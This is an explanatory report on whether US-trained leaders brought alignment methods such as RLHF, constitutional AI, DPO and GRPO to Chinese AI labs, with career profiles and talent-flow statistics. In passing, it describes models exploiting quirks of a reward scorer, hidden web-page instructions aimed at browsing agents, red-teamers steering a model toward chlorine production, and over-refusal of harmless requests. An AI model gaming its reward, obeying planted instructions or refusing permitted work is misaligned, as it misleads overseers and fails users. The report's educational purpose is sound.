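# Returnee Leaders at Chinese AI Labs and the Origins of Their Alignment Practices

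## The labs, the training methods and the question

Since 2023, a small group of Chinese companies has built large language models that come close to the best American ones. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run the model on their own machines. Several of the companies have research leaders who earned doctorates in the United States or worked at Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. In this report, a returnee leader is a founder or research head with this background, including one who still works from the United States. A home-trained leader earned their degrees and held their main jobs in China.

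American companies and universities published most of the early work on alignment, which in practice means getting a model to behave as its makers intend. Returnee leaders may have brought those methods back to China, but this is hard to test because the same methods are in papers that anyone can read.

### Six labs

Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi chatbot, in 2023. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan among Moonshot's backers, and describes Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, as the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot released its current model, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It removed hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking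 skills* (Constantin, 2026).

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops its models in a research division called Seed and sells them under the name Doubao, which is also the name of its chatbot. Doubao had more than 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to reports collected on DoNews' *字节Seed* page. Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed, came from Google. ByteDance released the Seed 2.1 models, Pro and Turbo, on 23 June 2026. The company says it used feedback from users and developers to guide their development, according to *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026).

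DeepSeek grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, trained in China. DeepSeek launched its current model, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September while phasing out the older V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). Its release list shows a revised version on 17 October but, as of early November, had no entry for the larger V4.1-Pro that the company had promised (DeepSeek, 2026). Flash was still the production model in early December, going by TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

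Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It makes the GLM models and released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. The Qwen team is part of the e-commerce group Alibaba and has published open weights under the Qwen name since 2023. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI to help lead their development.

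Investment and staff moves link the six labs, so treating them as independent cases leads to overcounting. Alibaba and Tencent both compete with Moonshot and own part of it. Tencent also put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, more than any other outside investor, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*. According to an April 2026 report on the DoNews page, more than 70 people left Seed within a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent.

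### What post-training does

A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training is everything a lab does afterwards to make it useful and well-behaved. If someone types "How do I unclog my shower drain?", a model that has only learned to predict text may well continue with "And does anyone know a decent plumber?", because one question often follows another on the web pages it learned from.

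Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests. People write good answers to a few thousand requests, and the lab trains the model to predict those answers as it earlier predicted web pages. The model will now answer a question about a clogged drain, probably with numbered steps. But it is only imitating. It has no signal about which of two passable replies is better, and it may suggest bleach in step two and an acid-based drain cleaner in step three, which together release chlorine gas.

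Preference training supplies the missing signal by training the model towards answers that people, or another model, judge better. The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The lab samples two or more replies to the same request and asks people which they prefer. It then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that reproduces those choices. The usual assumption is

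P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of two means 88%. Only differences between scores carry information.

In the last stage the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Pushed too far, this teaches the model to exploit quirks of the scorer. Labs therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

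total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

*x* is the request, *y* is the reply, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. A large β keeps the model close to how it was before this stage.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, by Long Ouyang and colleagues, made this sequence the standard recipe. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked replies, and raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the drain example, RLHF probably yields a reply that starts with pulling the hair out by hand, because people find that helpful. Whether RLHF fixes the chlorine problem depends on the raters, because someone who doesn't know the chemistry will pick the more confident answer.

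In AI feedback, a model's judgments can replace some of the human ones. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, has two phases. In the first, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewrites. In the second, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and those picks train the reward model. Anthropic used human comparisons for helpfulness and AI comparisons for harmlessness. A principle such as "choose the answer less likely to lead to injury" would favour a drain reply that warns against mixing cleaners, provided the judging model has learned that some mixtures release chlorine gas. The method also puts the developer's values in writing, so people can debate them.

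With a rubric reward, a model checks a single answer against written criteria and turns the result into a score. A rubric for the drain question might have three criteria: warns against mixing cleaners (3 points), suggests a mechanical fix first (2 points), and stays under 150 words (1 point). A long reply that meets the first two gets 5/6 of the reward. A rubric tends to be narrower than a constitution, often specific to one request, and it grades each answer by itself rather than against another. But a lab can also write general principles into a rubric or have the judge compare two answers under it, and whether to call that constitutional AI is largely a matter of taste. This makes it harder to trace a Chinese training recipe to an American lab, because a resemblance to constitutional AI may be only the shared idea of a model grading against written text.

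Two variants come up often in Chinese technical reports. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs the reinforcement learning stage by sampling a group of answers to one request and rewarding each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. This avoids training an extra network to estimate the expected score.

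Much post-training is meant to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and has little to do with manners or safety. For these skills, a program can supply the reward by checking the answer or running the tests, and labs now spend heavily on this. In the launch post on its Kimi site, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, used for joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". DeepSeek credits larger-scale reinforcement learning for part of V4.1-Flash's benchmark gains. So even if a lab is very good at post-training and learned it from the best, we can't infer much about how it handles a dangerous request.

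### Testing, refusing and publishing

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, to find its weaknesses before others do. A red-teamer might pose as the person with the blocked drain and steer the conversation, one question at a time, towards producing chlorine on purpose. People can write these attacks by hand, or a second model can generate thousands of them. Successful attacks often become training data.

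A refusal is when a model declines to answer. Most developers want a model to refuse the request for deliberate chlorine production. If it also refuses the original drain question because chemicals are involved, that is over-refusal. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can conflict with avoiding over-refusal, because carelessly rewarding caution also teaches the model to turn away harmless people.

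Some blocking is done by a provider filter, a separate system run by the company that stops a request before it reaches the model or withdraws an answer before the user sees it. Downloaded weights do not include this filter, so the same model can seem strict in its maker's app and lax on someone's own server. A test in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in the other.

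A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests and their results. It should let an outsider see what the developer tried, how often the model failed and what changed before release. DeepSeek's launch post for V4.1-Flash, which gives benchmarks, memory savings and prices, is not a system card, and neither is a technical report that covers only architecture and training.

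A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for in current and future models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and commits to certain steps if it finds them. A lab can have a published framework or careful testing without having the other.

### When the methods appeared

The dates matter because returnees could not have brought a method home from an employer that developed it only after they left. Publication dates lag development slightly, since staff know about a method some months before outsiders do.

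| Method | First published | By |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for video games and simulated robots | June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| RLHF for a language model | September 2019 | OpenAI |
| InstructGPT (RLHF for following instructions) | January 2022, paper in March | OpenAI |
| Red-teaming of one language model by another | February 2022 | DeepMind |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Anthropic |
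| GPT-4's system card, with rubric-based rewards for refusals | March 2023 | OpenAI |
| DPO | May 2023 | Stanford University |
| First frontier safety framework | September 2023 | Anthropic |
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, on rubrics written for each request | July 2025 | Scale AI |

RLHF for language models took about two and a half years to get from a research demonstration to a product. The 2019 work trained GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise articles. OpenAI used the method to produce better summaries in 2020, and then to train InstructGPT. Rubrics predate the work in the last row. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave a model a written rubric and had it classify answers, for instance as a proper refusal or as disallowed content. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing innocent ones. OpenAI published its safety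 framework in December 2023, after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Yang and Wu, the two best-known returnee leaders, had very different opportunities to learn these methods in America. Yang finished his doctorate in 2019, the year of the first language-model RLHF paper, so he can't have learned the InstructGPT recipe or constitutional AI on the job there. Wu stayed at Google until about the start of 2025. By then everything in the table except the last row was public, and Google had been training its own chatbots for years, so the dates rule out almost none of these methods for him.

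### The question

Even where the dates fit, other explanations are possible. A lab may have taken a method from a paper, as any competent team could. It may have reproduced another developer's practices through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A model trained on enough of ChatGPT's answers will tend to copy its refusals too, whoever runs the lab. Or Chinese regulation may require the behaviour, in which case a founder's years in Pittsburgh or California would not explain it.

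DeepSeek and Z.ai provide a comparison because their leaders trained in China. If they train and test their models much as the returnee-led labs Moonshot and ByteDance do, a leader's career abroad explains little. The comparison is rough because it covers six labs that share investors and recruit one another's staff, and all of them may employ returnees in less senior roles. Better evidence would be a lab using a method before anyone had published it, choosing among several published methods one that the leader's old employer and few others used, or changing its practices soon after the leader arrived.

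Do these labs' practices show signs of the organisations their leaders came from, beyond what any reader of published papers could have adopted?

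## The leaders' careers and what they worked on in the United States

What a leader could have brought home depends on when they were abroad and what they worked on. The table covers nine people with American degrees or employers and five whose careers were in China. It adds two Shanghai startups, StepFun and MiniMax, to the six labs already introduced. Most of the nine became known for work in computer vision, translation, language models or data systems, and only a few did work related to preference training.

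| Leader | Lab and role | Training and earlier jobs | Research subject | Did the US work touch preference training or safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot, founder | Carnegie Mellon doctorate, 2015–2019; intern at Facebook (2017) and Google Brain (from 2018) | Language models, long texts | No, though one paper had people teach an agent |
| Wu Yuxin | Moonshot, co-founder | Carnegie Mellon master's, 2016; Facebook; Google Brain | Computer vision, then foundation models | Not at Facebook; unclear at Google |
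| Zhou Xinyu | Moonshot, co-founder | Tsinghua bachelor's; Megvii | Efficient vision networks | No US work |
| Zhang Yutao | Moonshot, co-founder | Tsinghua doctorate; Recurrent AI | Data mining | No US work |
| Wu Yonghui | ByteDance Seed, head | Google, about 2008 to early 2025 | Translation, then Gemini | Yes, through Gemini |
| Qiao Siyuan | Seed, early 2025 to late 2025 | Johns Hopkins doctorate, 2021; Google | Computer vision | Unclear |
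| Jiang Lu | Seed, February 2024 to 2025 | Google | Video generation | Not his main subject |
| Gu Quanquan | Seed, researcher | Professor at UCLA | Machine learning theory, protein models | Yes, directly |
| Yao Shunyu | Tencent, chief AI scientist | Princeton doctorate, 2024; OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Agents | Indirectly |
| Zhou Jingren | Alibaba, head of the lab behind Qwen | Columbia doctorate; Microsoft, until 2015 | Large-scale data processing | No |
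| Jiang Daxin | StepFun, founder | Doctorate at Buffalo; Microsoft in Beijing, until 2023 | Search and language understanding | Not in the US; instruction training in Beijing |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek, founder | Zhejiang University; a hedge fund | Electronic engineering, trading | No US work |
| Tang Jie | Z.ai, founder | Tsinghua doctorate and professorship | Data mining, language models | No US work |
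| Yan Junjie | MiniMax, founder | Chinese Academy of Sciences doctorate; SenseTime | Computer vision | No US work |

### Moonshot's founders

Yang finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and began his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon the same year. MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin* wrongly gives 2015 as the year he completed the doctorate. Carnegie Mellon gives 2019, according to The National, and Siebel Scholars' *Zhilin Yang* lists him in the class of 2019. The earlier date would make his time at Google and Meta look like four years of employment, but he was an intern at both companies during his four-year doctorate.

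Yang was at Facebook AI Research, part of what is now Meta, from May to August 2017, where Jason Weston mentored him. In May 2018 he started at Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research groups, under Quoc Le. These dates come from Yang's website.

Of his work in the United States, only the project from his summer at Facebook looks a little like preference training. In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) paid online workers to teach a virtual dragon to follow orders in a text adventure game. A worker would play out a short series of actions, such as going to the bedroom, removing a helmet and putting it on the bed, and then write an order that should produce those actions. Each order and its actions became a training example.

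The new part was a competition among the workers. Each round had 30 workers, and the researchers trained a separate model for each one, using that worker's examples plus everyone's examples from earlier rounds. They then tested each model on the other workers' examples and on a shared test set, and paid a bonus to the workers whose models scored highest. Examples that were too easy or too hard didn't help the model, so workers had a reason to aim in between. Over five rounds, this beat the ordinary method of paying a fixed price per example, for the same total spending.

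Yang had worked on learning from people as early as 2017, but his Facebook project used supervised fine-tuning with a clever way of collecting data. The first RLHF paper came out halfway through the internship, and Yang could certainly have read it, but nobody in his project compared two of the agent's attempts and said which was better.

At Google, Yang worked on how language models use context. Models of the time split long texts into fixed-length pieces and processed each one without information from the piece before. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) saved the model's internal state after each piece and used it when processing the next. Their model could learn connections between words 450% further apart than a standard transformer could. Ordinary language models are trained to predict each word from the words to its left. XLNet, which Yang released in June 2019, was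 trained to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders, so it learned to use context from both sides.

Neither project involved people judging answers. NVIDIA's *Zhilin Yang*, a profile from his time as one of the company's doctoral fellows, does list interaction with people among his ways of teaching language to machines, alongside learning from unlabelled text, which became the focus of his career.

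Yang returned to China in 2019. Meta described large-scale RLHF in its Llama 2 report in July 2023, nearly six years after his internship there. Google's report on the first Gemini models, which covers RLHF and a method loosely based on constitutional AI, came out in December 2023. Yang may well have kept in touch with friends at both companies, but he can't have learned their RLHF practice by working there.

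He seems to have brought an interest in long texts from those years to Moonshot. Kimi's selling point at its launch in October 2023 was that it could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, and Moonshot raised this to 2 million in early 2024, according to Caixin Global. It is hard to prove that Transformer-XL led to this, since other labs were also lengthening their models' context. Still, his known speciality appeared early and prominently in the lab's product, which is the kind of link one would hope to find for alignment too.

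Yang also learned a good deal about large models after returning to China. He founded Recurrent AI with Zhang Yutao and Chen Qicong, a Carnegie Mellon graduate, and the company worked with Huawei's cloud business on the Pangu language model in 2021. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* names him as a technical contributor to Pangu and to Wudao, another early Chinese large model. His website lists the GLM paper among his 2022 publications, and Z.ai still uses the GLM name for its models. By the time he started Moonshot, he had spent about as long building language models in China as studying them in Pittsburgh.

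His three co-founders have more mixed backgrounds than Moonshot's image suggests. Some profiles list doctorates from Carnegie Mellon for both Wu Yuxin and Zhou Xinyu, but Wu's homepage lists a 2016 master's degree in computer vision from there and no doctorate. Tech Buzz China (2026) lists only a bachelor's degree for Zhou, from Tsinghua, after which he joined the Beijing computer-vision company Megvii. There he was joint first author of the ShuffleNet paper, on image-recognition networks small enough to run on a phone. The third co-founder, Zhang, earned his doctorate at Tsinghua under Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, according to Tech Buzz China (2026).

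That leaves Wu Yuxin as the only co-founder with an American career. Tech Buzz China's *WU Yuxin (吴育昕)* (2026) reports that at FAIR, Facebook's research lab, he wrote Detectron2, a widely used program for finding objects in images. He also worked there with Kaiming He to develop group normalisation, which keeps the training of image networks stable. He then worked on foundation models at Google Brain. Of the Moonshot founders' positions, this one is the most likely to have exposed them to RLHF, since it came later than Yang's internship and closer to ChatGPT. But work on foundation models can range from chip-level engineering to chat training, and he describes his expertise as research and infrastructure for deep learning and computer vision.

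Zhou is Moonshot's head of algorithms and Zhang is its chief technology officer. Two of the people with the most say over how Kimi is trained were therefore educated in China, although nearly every profile of the company emphasizes its founder's years in Pittsburgh.

### ByteDance Seed

According to The Information, Wu Yonghui spent 17 years at Google, where he was a vice president and one of the main researchers in charge of Gemini, before ByteDance hired him in early 2025. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* adds that he was a Google Fellow and that ByteDance put him in charge of basic research, reporting directly to its chief executive, Liang Rubo. He reportedly still works from California.

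Wu is best known for Google's neural machine translation system. He was first author of the 2016 paper on it, and the paper contains an early relative of RLHF. The team first trained the system to reproduce human translations. They then let it produce translations of its own, scored each one automatically, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring translations more likely. The training maximised a sum of two parts:

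α · log P(human translation | source sentence) + average score of the system's own translations

The first part, weighted by α, kept the system close to ordinary translation, somewhat like the drift penalty in RLHF. The score was based on how many runs of one to four words the system's translation shared with a human one, and both missing and extra words lowered the score.

This raised the system's English-to-French score on the standard automatic measure by about one point, but people who rated the translations did not like them any better. RLHF is meant to close this gap between matching a reference translation and being better for a reader. Wu had therefore met the central problem of preference training several years before most of the field, in a setting where the reward was a formula. He did not solve it by asking people to compare translations, so his paper is not an RLHF paper.

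Wu's later work was much closer to alignment. Google trained Gemini with RLHF, according to its 2023 report. For safety, the Gemini team also wrote parts of Google's content policy into prompts as a kind of constitution, and had a model revise answers and choose between candidates. Wu was senior enough to have known all of this in detail. Outsiders can't tell how much of it he directed, because the report names many hundreds of contributors and his responsibilities covered much more than chat behaviour. Of the returnee leaders, he has the best opportunity to carry an American lab's alignment practice to China, but his biography doesn't show that he has done so.

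Former Google colleagues also joined Seed, and some soon left. Qiao Siyuan earned his doctorate at Johns Hopkins in 2021, worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, and followed Wu to ByteDance in early 2025. He had left for Meta by 19 November that year, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu, who had led Google's VideoPoet video-generation project, joined ByteDance in February 2024, a year before Wu, and left for Apple in 2025. Tian Zhi, a senior member of the visual model team who had come from a Chinese startup, also left in 2025.

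Qiao spent less than a year at Seed. He might have contributed a good deal to a model in that time, but he would have had trouble establishing a way of working that outlasted him. Jiang worked on video. A count of ex-Google staff at Seed would include both, so it is a poor measure of how much of Google's alignment practice reached ByteDance.

Gu Quanquan is the closest to an alignment specialist. He is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and has also held a position at ByteDance, where his projects included models of proteins. In January 2024 his UCLA group published SPIN, a method in which a language model learns to distinguish its own answers from human-written ones and to write more like the human ones. A few months later the group published SPPO, which treats preference training as a game between successive versions of a model, where the version whose answers a judge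 prefers wins. Both are alignment research in the narrow sense. They were public from the day they appeared, so ByteDance's rivals could have used them just as easily.

### Former OpenAI and Microsoft researchers

Tencent's Yao Shunyu has the most recent experience at a leading American lab. He finished a doctorate at Princeton in 2024 and joined OpenAI that year. A physicist with the same name took a doctorate at Stanford, worked at Anthropic and left in 2025 for Google DeepMind. Tencent's Yao never worked at Anthropic, so anyone who argues that he brought constitutional AI to Tencent from Anthropic, which invented the method, has confused the two men.

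Yao studies agents, which are models that act as well as answer. In ReAct, his best-known method, a language model writes out a thought, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result before writing the next thought. At OpenAI he worked on Operator, which controls a web browser, and on Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI published a system card for each. Operator's card described attacks in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent, and the product asked users to confirm steps such as a purchase. So Yao has seen OpenAI safety-test a product up close, even though his own research was about making agents capable.

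He made his first public appearance in his Tencent role in January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. By March he was also recruiting heavily from Seed. GMT8 Press' *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026) names four people who now report to him. Three of them worked on platforms or infrastructure. The fourth, Yuan Yufeng, led Seed's team on reinforcement learning algorithms and probably brought more usable knowledge of post-training to Tencent than the other three did. If Tencent's reinforcement learning begins to look like Seed's, Yuan's move would be a simpler explanation than a shared origin in the United States.

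Zhou Jingren has a doctorate from Columbia University and worked at Microsoft on systems that spread data processing over thousands of machines. He joined Alibaba in 2015, two years before the first RLHF paper, so his American work could not have included RLHF. He later took charge of the laboratory that makes Qwen.

Jiang Daxin, who founded StepFun in 2023, also has an American doctorate, from the State University of New York at Buffalo, but he worked for Microsoft in Beijing, on search and language understanding. He is the last author of Microsoft's April 2023 WizardLM paper, an influential example of distillation. WizardLM had ChatGPT rewrite simple requests into harder ones and answer them, then trained a smaller model on the results. Jiang learned post-training at an American company while working in China, so sorting people by country of residence would misclassify him.

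### The leaders who trained in China

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and made his money in quantitative trading, where computers choose the trades. Yan Junjie of MiniMax earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was a vice president at SenseTime, a company known for face recognition. Like Yang, neither had a background in chatbot alignment.

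Tang Jie of Z.ai is a professor at Tsinghua, as Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports. He taught Yang when Yang was an undergraduate, supervised Zhang's doctorate, and worked with Yang on GLM. Caixin Global quotes him calling Yang the best student he had seen in years. These ties complicate the comparison this report depends on. Moonshot counts as returnee-led and Z.ai as home-trained, but two of Moonshot's four founders learned research in the laboratory from which Z.ai grew. If the two companies turn out to train their models alike, Yang's years abroad may have made little difference, or Tang's students may share habits they learned from him.

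DeepSeek makes a cleaner contrast, because Liang has no such tie to Moonshot's founders. But The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025) reports that, according to Moonshot's engineers, K2, the model that revived the company in July 2025, relied heavily on DeepSeek's models.

### What Yang, Wu and Yao have said

Yang rarely gives interviews, and when he does he talks mostly about making models more capable. In one of the translated *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, he divides general AI technology into three layers. The lowest is next-word prediction at ever larger scale, which he calls the same for everyone. He is more hopeful about finding differences in the upper layers. He doesn't present the basic method as something one brings back from Google, which is some evidence about how he sees his own training.

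In March 2026 he gave a keynote at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on making models turn energy into intelligence more efficiently. 李 (2026), in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*, reports him saying that many things people used to regard as standard are now open to challenge. His examples were the Adam optimiser, which adjusts a model's weights during training, and two building blocks of current networks, residual connections and attention. All three came out of work at universities and companies outside China or at Microsoft's lab in Beijing, and he argued that Moonshot could improve on them. A founder who wants to be known for replacing inherited methods has little reason to mention the ones he kept, so his silence about American alignment practices is weak evidence that he kept none of them.

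Yang addressed risk more directly at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu held in January 2026 and that ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers in translation. He closed his talk by describing a conversation with Kimi about whether people should keep developing AI that might one day threaten them. He agreed with the chatbot's reply that stopping would mean giving up a higher ceiling for human civilisation, and said that fear of possible risks should not stop the technology's development. His remarks concern whether to build such systems, so we can infer very little from them about what Moonshot does to make its models behave well.

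Reporting on what Yang took home from America concerns office life. NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?*, following a Wall Street Journal article, describes a company of about 300 people that avoids titles and hierarchy, with "direct communication" as Yang's motto. Nobody has offered evidence that this affects safety, though junior staff in a flat company may find it easier to object to a release.

Wu Yuxin made the most concrete remark about training behaviour. Answering users' questions in January 2026, he said that Moonshot reduces hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact, by improving its data and "penalizing the model when it hallucinates", as quoted by Tech Buzz China. He added that there was much room to improve. The penalty is a kind of reward for honesty, but he did not connect the idea with Google or Facebook, and many labs were doing the same by 2026.

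Wu Yonghui's name appears mostly on technical papers with long author lists, which are poor evidence of what he personally thinks about alignment. The translation paper does offer some evidence of how he works, because his team reported that human raters saw no benefit from the reinforcement learning when it could have published only the better automatic score.

Yao has written more about methods than either of them. In *The Second Half*, an essay he published in April 2025 while still at OpenAI, he argued that the field now has a working recipe for reinforcement learning on language models, which is to pre-train on a lot of text and then let the model reason as part of acting. He thinks the harder problem is deciding what to train for and how to measure it, because models keep beating benchmarks without becoming as useful as the scores suggest. Someone who believes this would probably invest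 in better tests, possibly including safety tests, but the essay is about usefulness.

At AGI-Next, Yao complained that Chinese researchers prefer what is "safe", by which he meant safe bets. He said Chinese labs like techniques that others have already proven and lack the drive to explore open problems such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. If he is right, these labs would adopt alignment methods such as RLHF or constitutional AI after papers had shown that they work, and would do so as readily under a leader trained in China as under a returnee.

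### How many came back

These leaders are a tiny and unusual group. Statistics on Chinese researchers as a whole show that more of them now work in China, and most of the increase seems to come from people who stayed there.

The largest study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which its China centre published in September 2026. It found that 41% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. "Top" here means having a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most competitive, and covers a broad group of 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers. The study traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them, using career histories they had entered on the conference's submission site (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The 2022 edition used a much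 smaller random sample, so the exact size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

The study counts authors as Chinese if they took their first degree in China. By this definition, 57% of the authors were Chinese, and 69% of those worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Chinese authors working in China therefore made up about 39% of all authors, out of the 41% who worked there, so China has gained its lead almost entirely with people who began their studies in the country.

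But the 69% includes both researchers who left China and returned and those who never left. The study attributes the rise to researchers staying in China, because jobs there have improved and American visas are harder to get. China still had a net loss of 1,729 researchers in 2025, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145. Conference authors are also a doubtful proxy for the people who run post-training at companies, many of whom publish little or nothing.

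Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. Yang, who left in 2019, was an exception, and his adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told the Wall Street Journal that he would not have done the same. Ant Group, Kuaishou and other Chinese companies went to NeurIPS in 2025 to recruit returnees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A doctoral student at the University of Texas gave KrASIA a personal estimate that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back.

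The best count for a single lab comes from Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, who updated their study of everyone named on DeepSeek's main papers in June 2026. The seven papers had 356 authors, and the study found career histories for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Eighty authors had been at an American institution at some point, and most of them now work in China.

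Returnees from the United States make up at most 30% of the authors with known careers, and people who never left make up more than half. Many of the returnees stayed only briefly. In the original study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the country. A year as a visiting student is long enough to make friends and read papers, but it is far less experience than Wu Yonghui's 17 years at Google. In the updated study, 13 authors had spent at least five years in the United States. Most of them also returned, and length of stay did not predict who returned.

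Johnston and Zegart describe the 80 as bringing home methods from the American research system. But their data records affiliations and citations, so it can't show whether anyone brought a method back. It also doesn't show who trains DeepSeek's models to refuse requests or to be polite, since an author list includes chip engineers and data specialists.

The study undercuts a simple contrast between home-grown and returnee labs. Only ten of the 31 core people who appear on all seven papers from DeepSeek, the standard example of home-grown talent, have spent their whole careers in Chinese institutions, so up to 21 have studied or worked abroad. Two of the four founders of Moonshot, the standard example of a returnee company, trained entirely in China.

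## How alignment methods travel: people, papers and model outputs

A method can pass from an American lab to a Chinese one through people, publications or the outputs of American models. Each route carries different things. Someone who remembers how Google instructed its raters can pass on advice that no paper contains. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up Claude's style of humour, even if nobody at the lab training it knows how Anthropic trains Claude.

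### What people carry

Papers on RLHF often leave out much of the daily work. Suppose a lab wants raters to compare answers about blocked drains. Someone has to decide whether a correct but curt answer beats a friendly, vague one, and what raters should do when both are wrong. A few weeks later, someone has to notice that the reward model has started scoring answers higher for being long. A person who has seen this before may know what fixed it and which plausible fixes didn't work. Papers rarely report failed attempts, so knowledge of them is probably the most valuable thing an experienced researcher brings.

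People also bring habits and contacts. A leader decides who reads samples of the model's answers before a release, whether the safety team can delay it, and whom to hire.

A leader can't legally bring the old employer's code, its training data or the judgments it bought from raters. Very senior people may not know the details of the training method either. A vice-president may know that a team rewrote its rater guidelines but not what the new ones say, and the engineer who wrote them would know more of the method. I therefore expect that someone like Wu Yonghui brought priorities and ways of organising a team to ByteDance, more than settings for a training run.

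In 2013, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed research on imprinting, the related idea that people and organisations take on features of their surroundings during short sensitive periods, such as a first job, and keep them after the surroundings change. If this holds for AI researchers, Wu's strongest imprint may come from Google around 2008, when it was mainly a search company, and Yang Zhilin's from a university in the years before chatbots. But Marquis and Tilcsik allow for several sensitive periods in one career, so Wu's move to Gemini could have been another.

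### What studies of returnees have found

Some of the most careful evidence on returning researchers comes from medicine. Since 1988 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has paid for African researchers to train in HIV research at American universities, and most have gone home afterwards. In *Return on Returns*, Fry and Ganguli (2023) measured what happened to the colleagues these returnees joined.

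The study covers 179 returnees and 2,519 scientists who already worked at the same institutions on HIV or other neglected tropical diseases. The comparison group was about 33,000 scientists in the same fields, with similar career lengths and publication records, at African institutions that no trainee returned to. Fry and Ganguli compared each scientist's output before and after the return, then subtracted the change in the comparison group. This removes the effects of lasting differences between individuals and of anything that raised output everywhere in a given year.

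The colleagues' output rose by 5.3%, from an average of 0.73 papers a year. That is about one extra paper for every five colleagues over five years, or 2.7 extra papers per returnee. The increase was in HIV research, the returnees' own field, with no sign of an increase in other subjects. Colleagues also won more grants. Their NIH funding rose more than their funding from Britain's Wellcome Trust, which is consistent with the returnees bringing back knowledge of the American system in particular. Only 1% of the colleagues wrote a paper with the returnee, so most of the help must have taken some other form. Fry and Ganguli think it was largely introductions to American scientists.

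The gains depended on how isolated colleagues had been. *Bridging the Gap* (Fry, 2022) found that only colleagues without existing links to scientists at top institutions benefited. Ganguli and Zheng Wang found something similar in China's Thousand Talents programme, which recruited scholars from abroad. According to Fry and Ganguli, the returnees' colleagues published more with foreign co-authors only at lower-ranked institutions, because most higher-ranked institutions already had those connections.

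Leading Chinese AI labs look much more like the higher-ranked institutions. Many of DeepSeek's authors have spent time at American institutions, and everyone at the lab can read a new paper the day it appears. One more returnee probably adds less to such a lab than to an African hospital with few foreign contacts.

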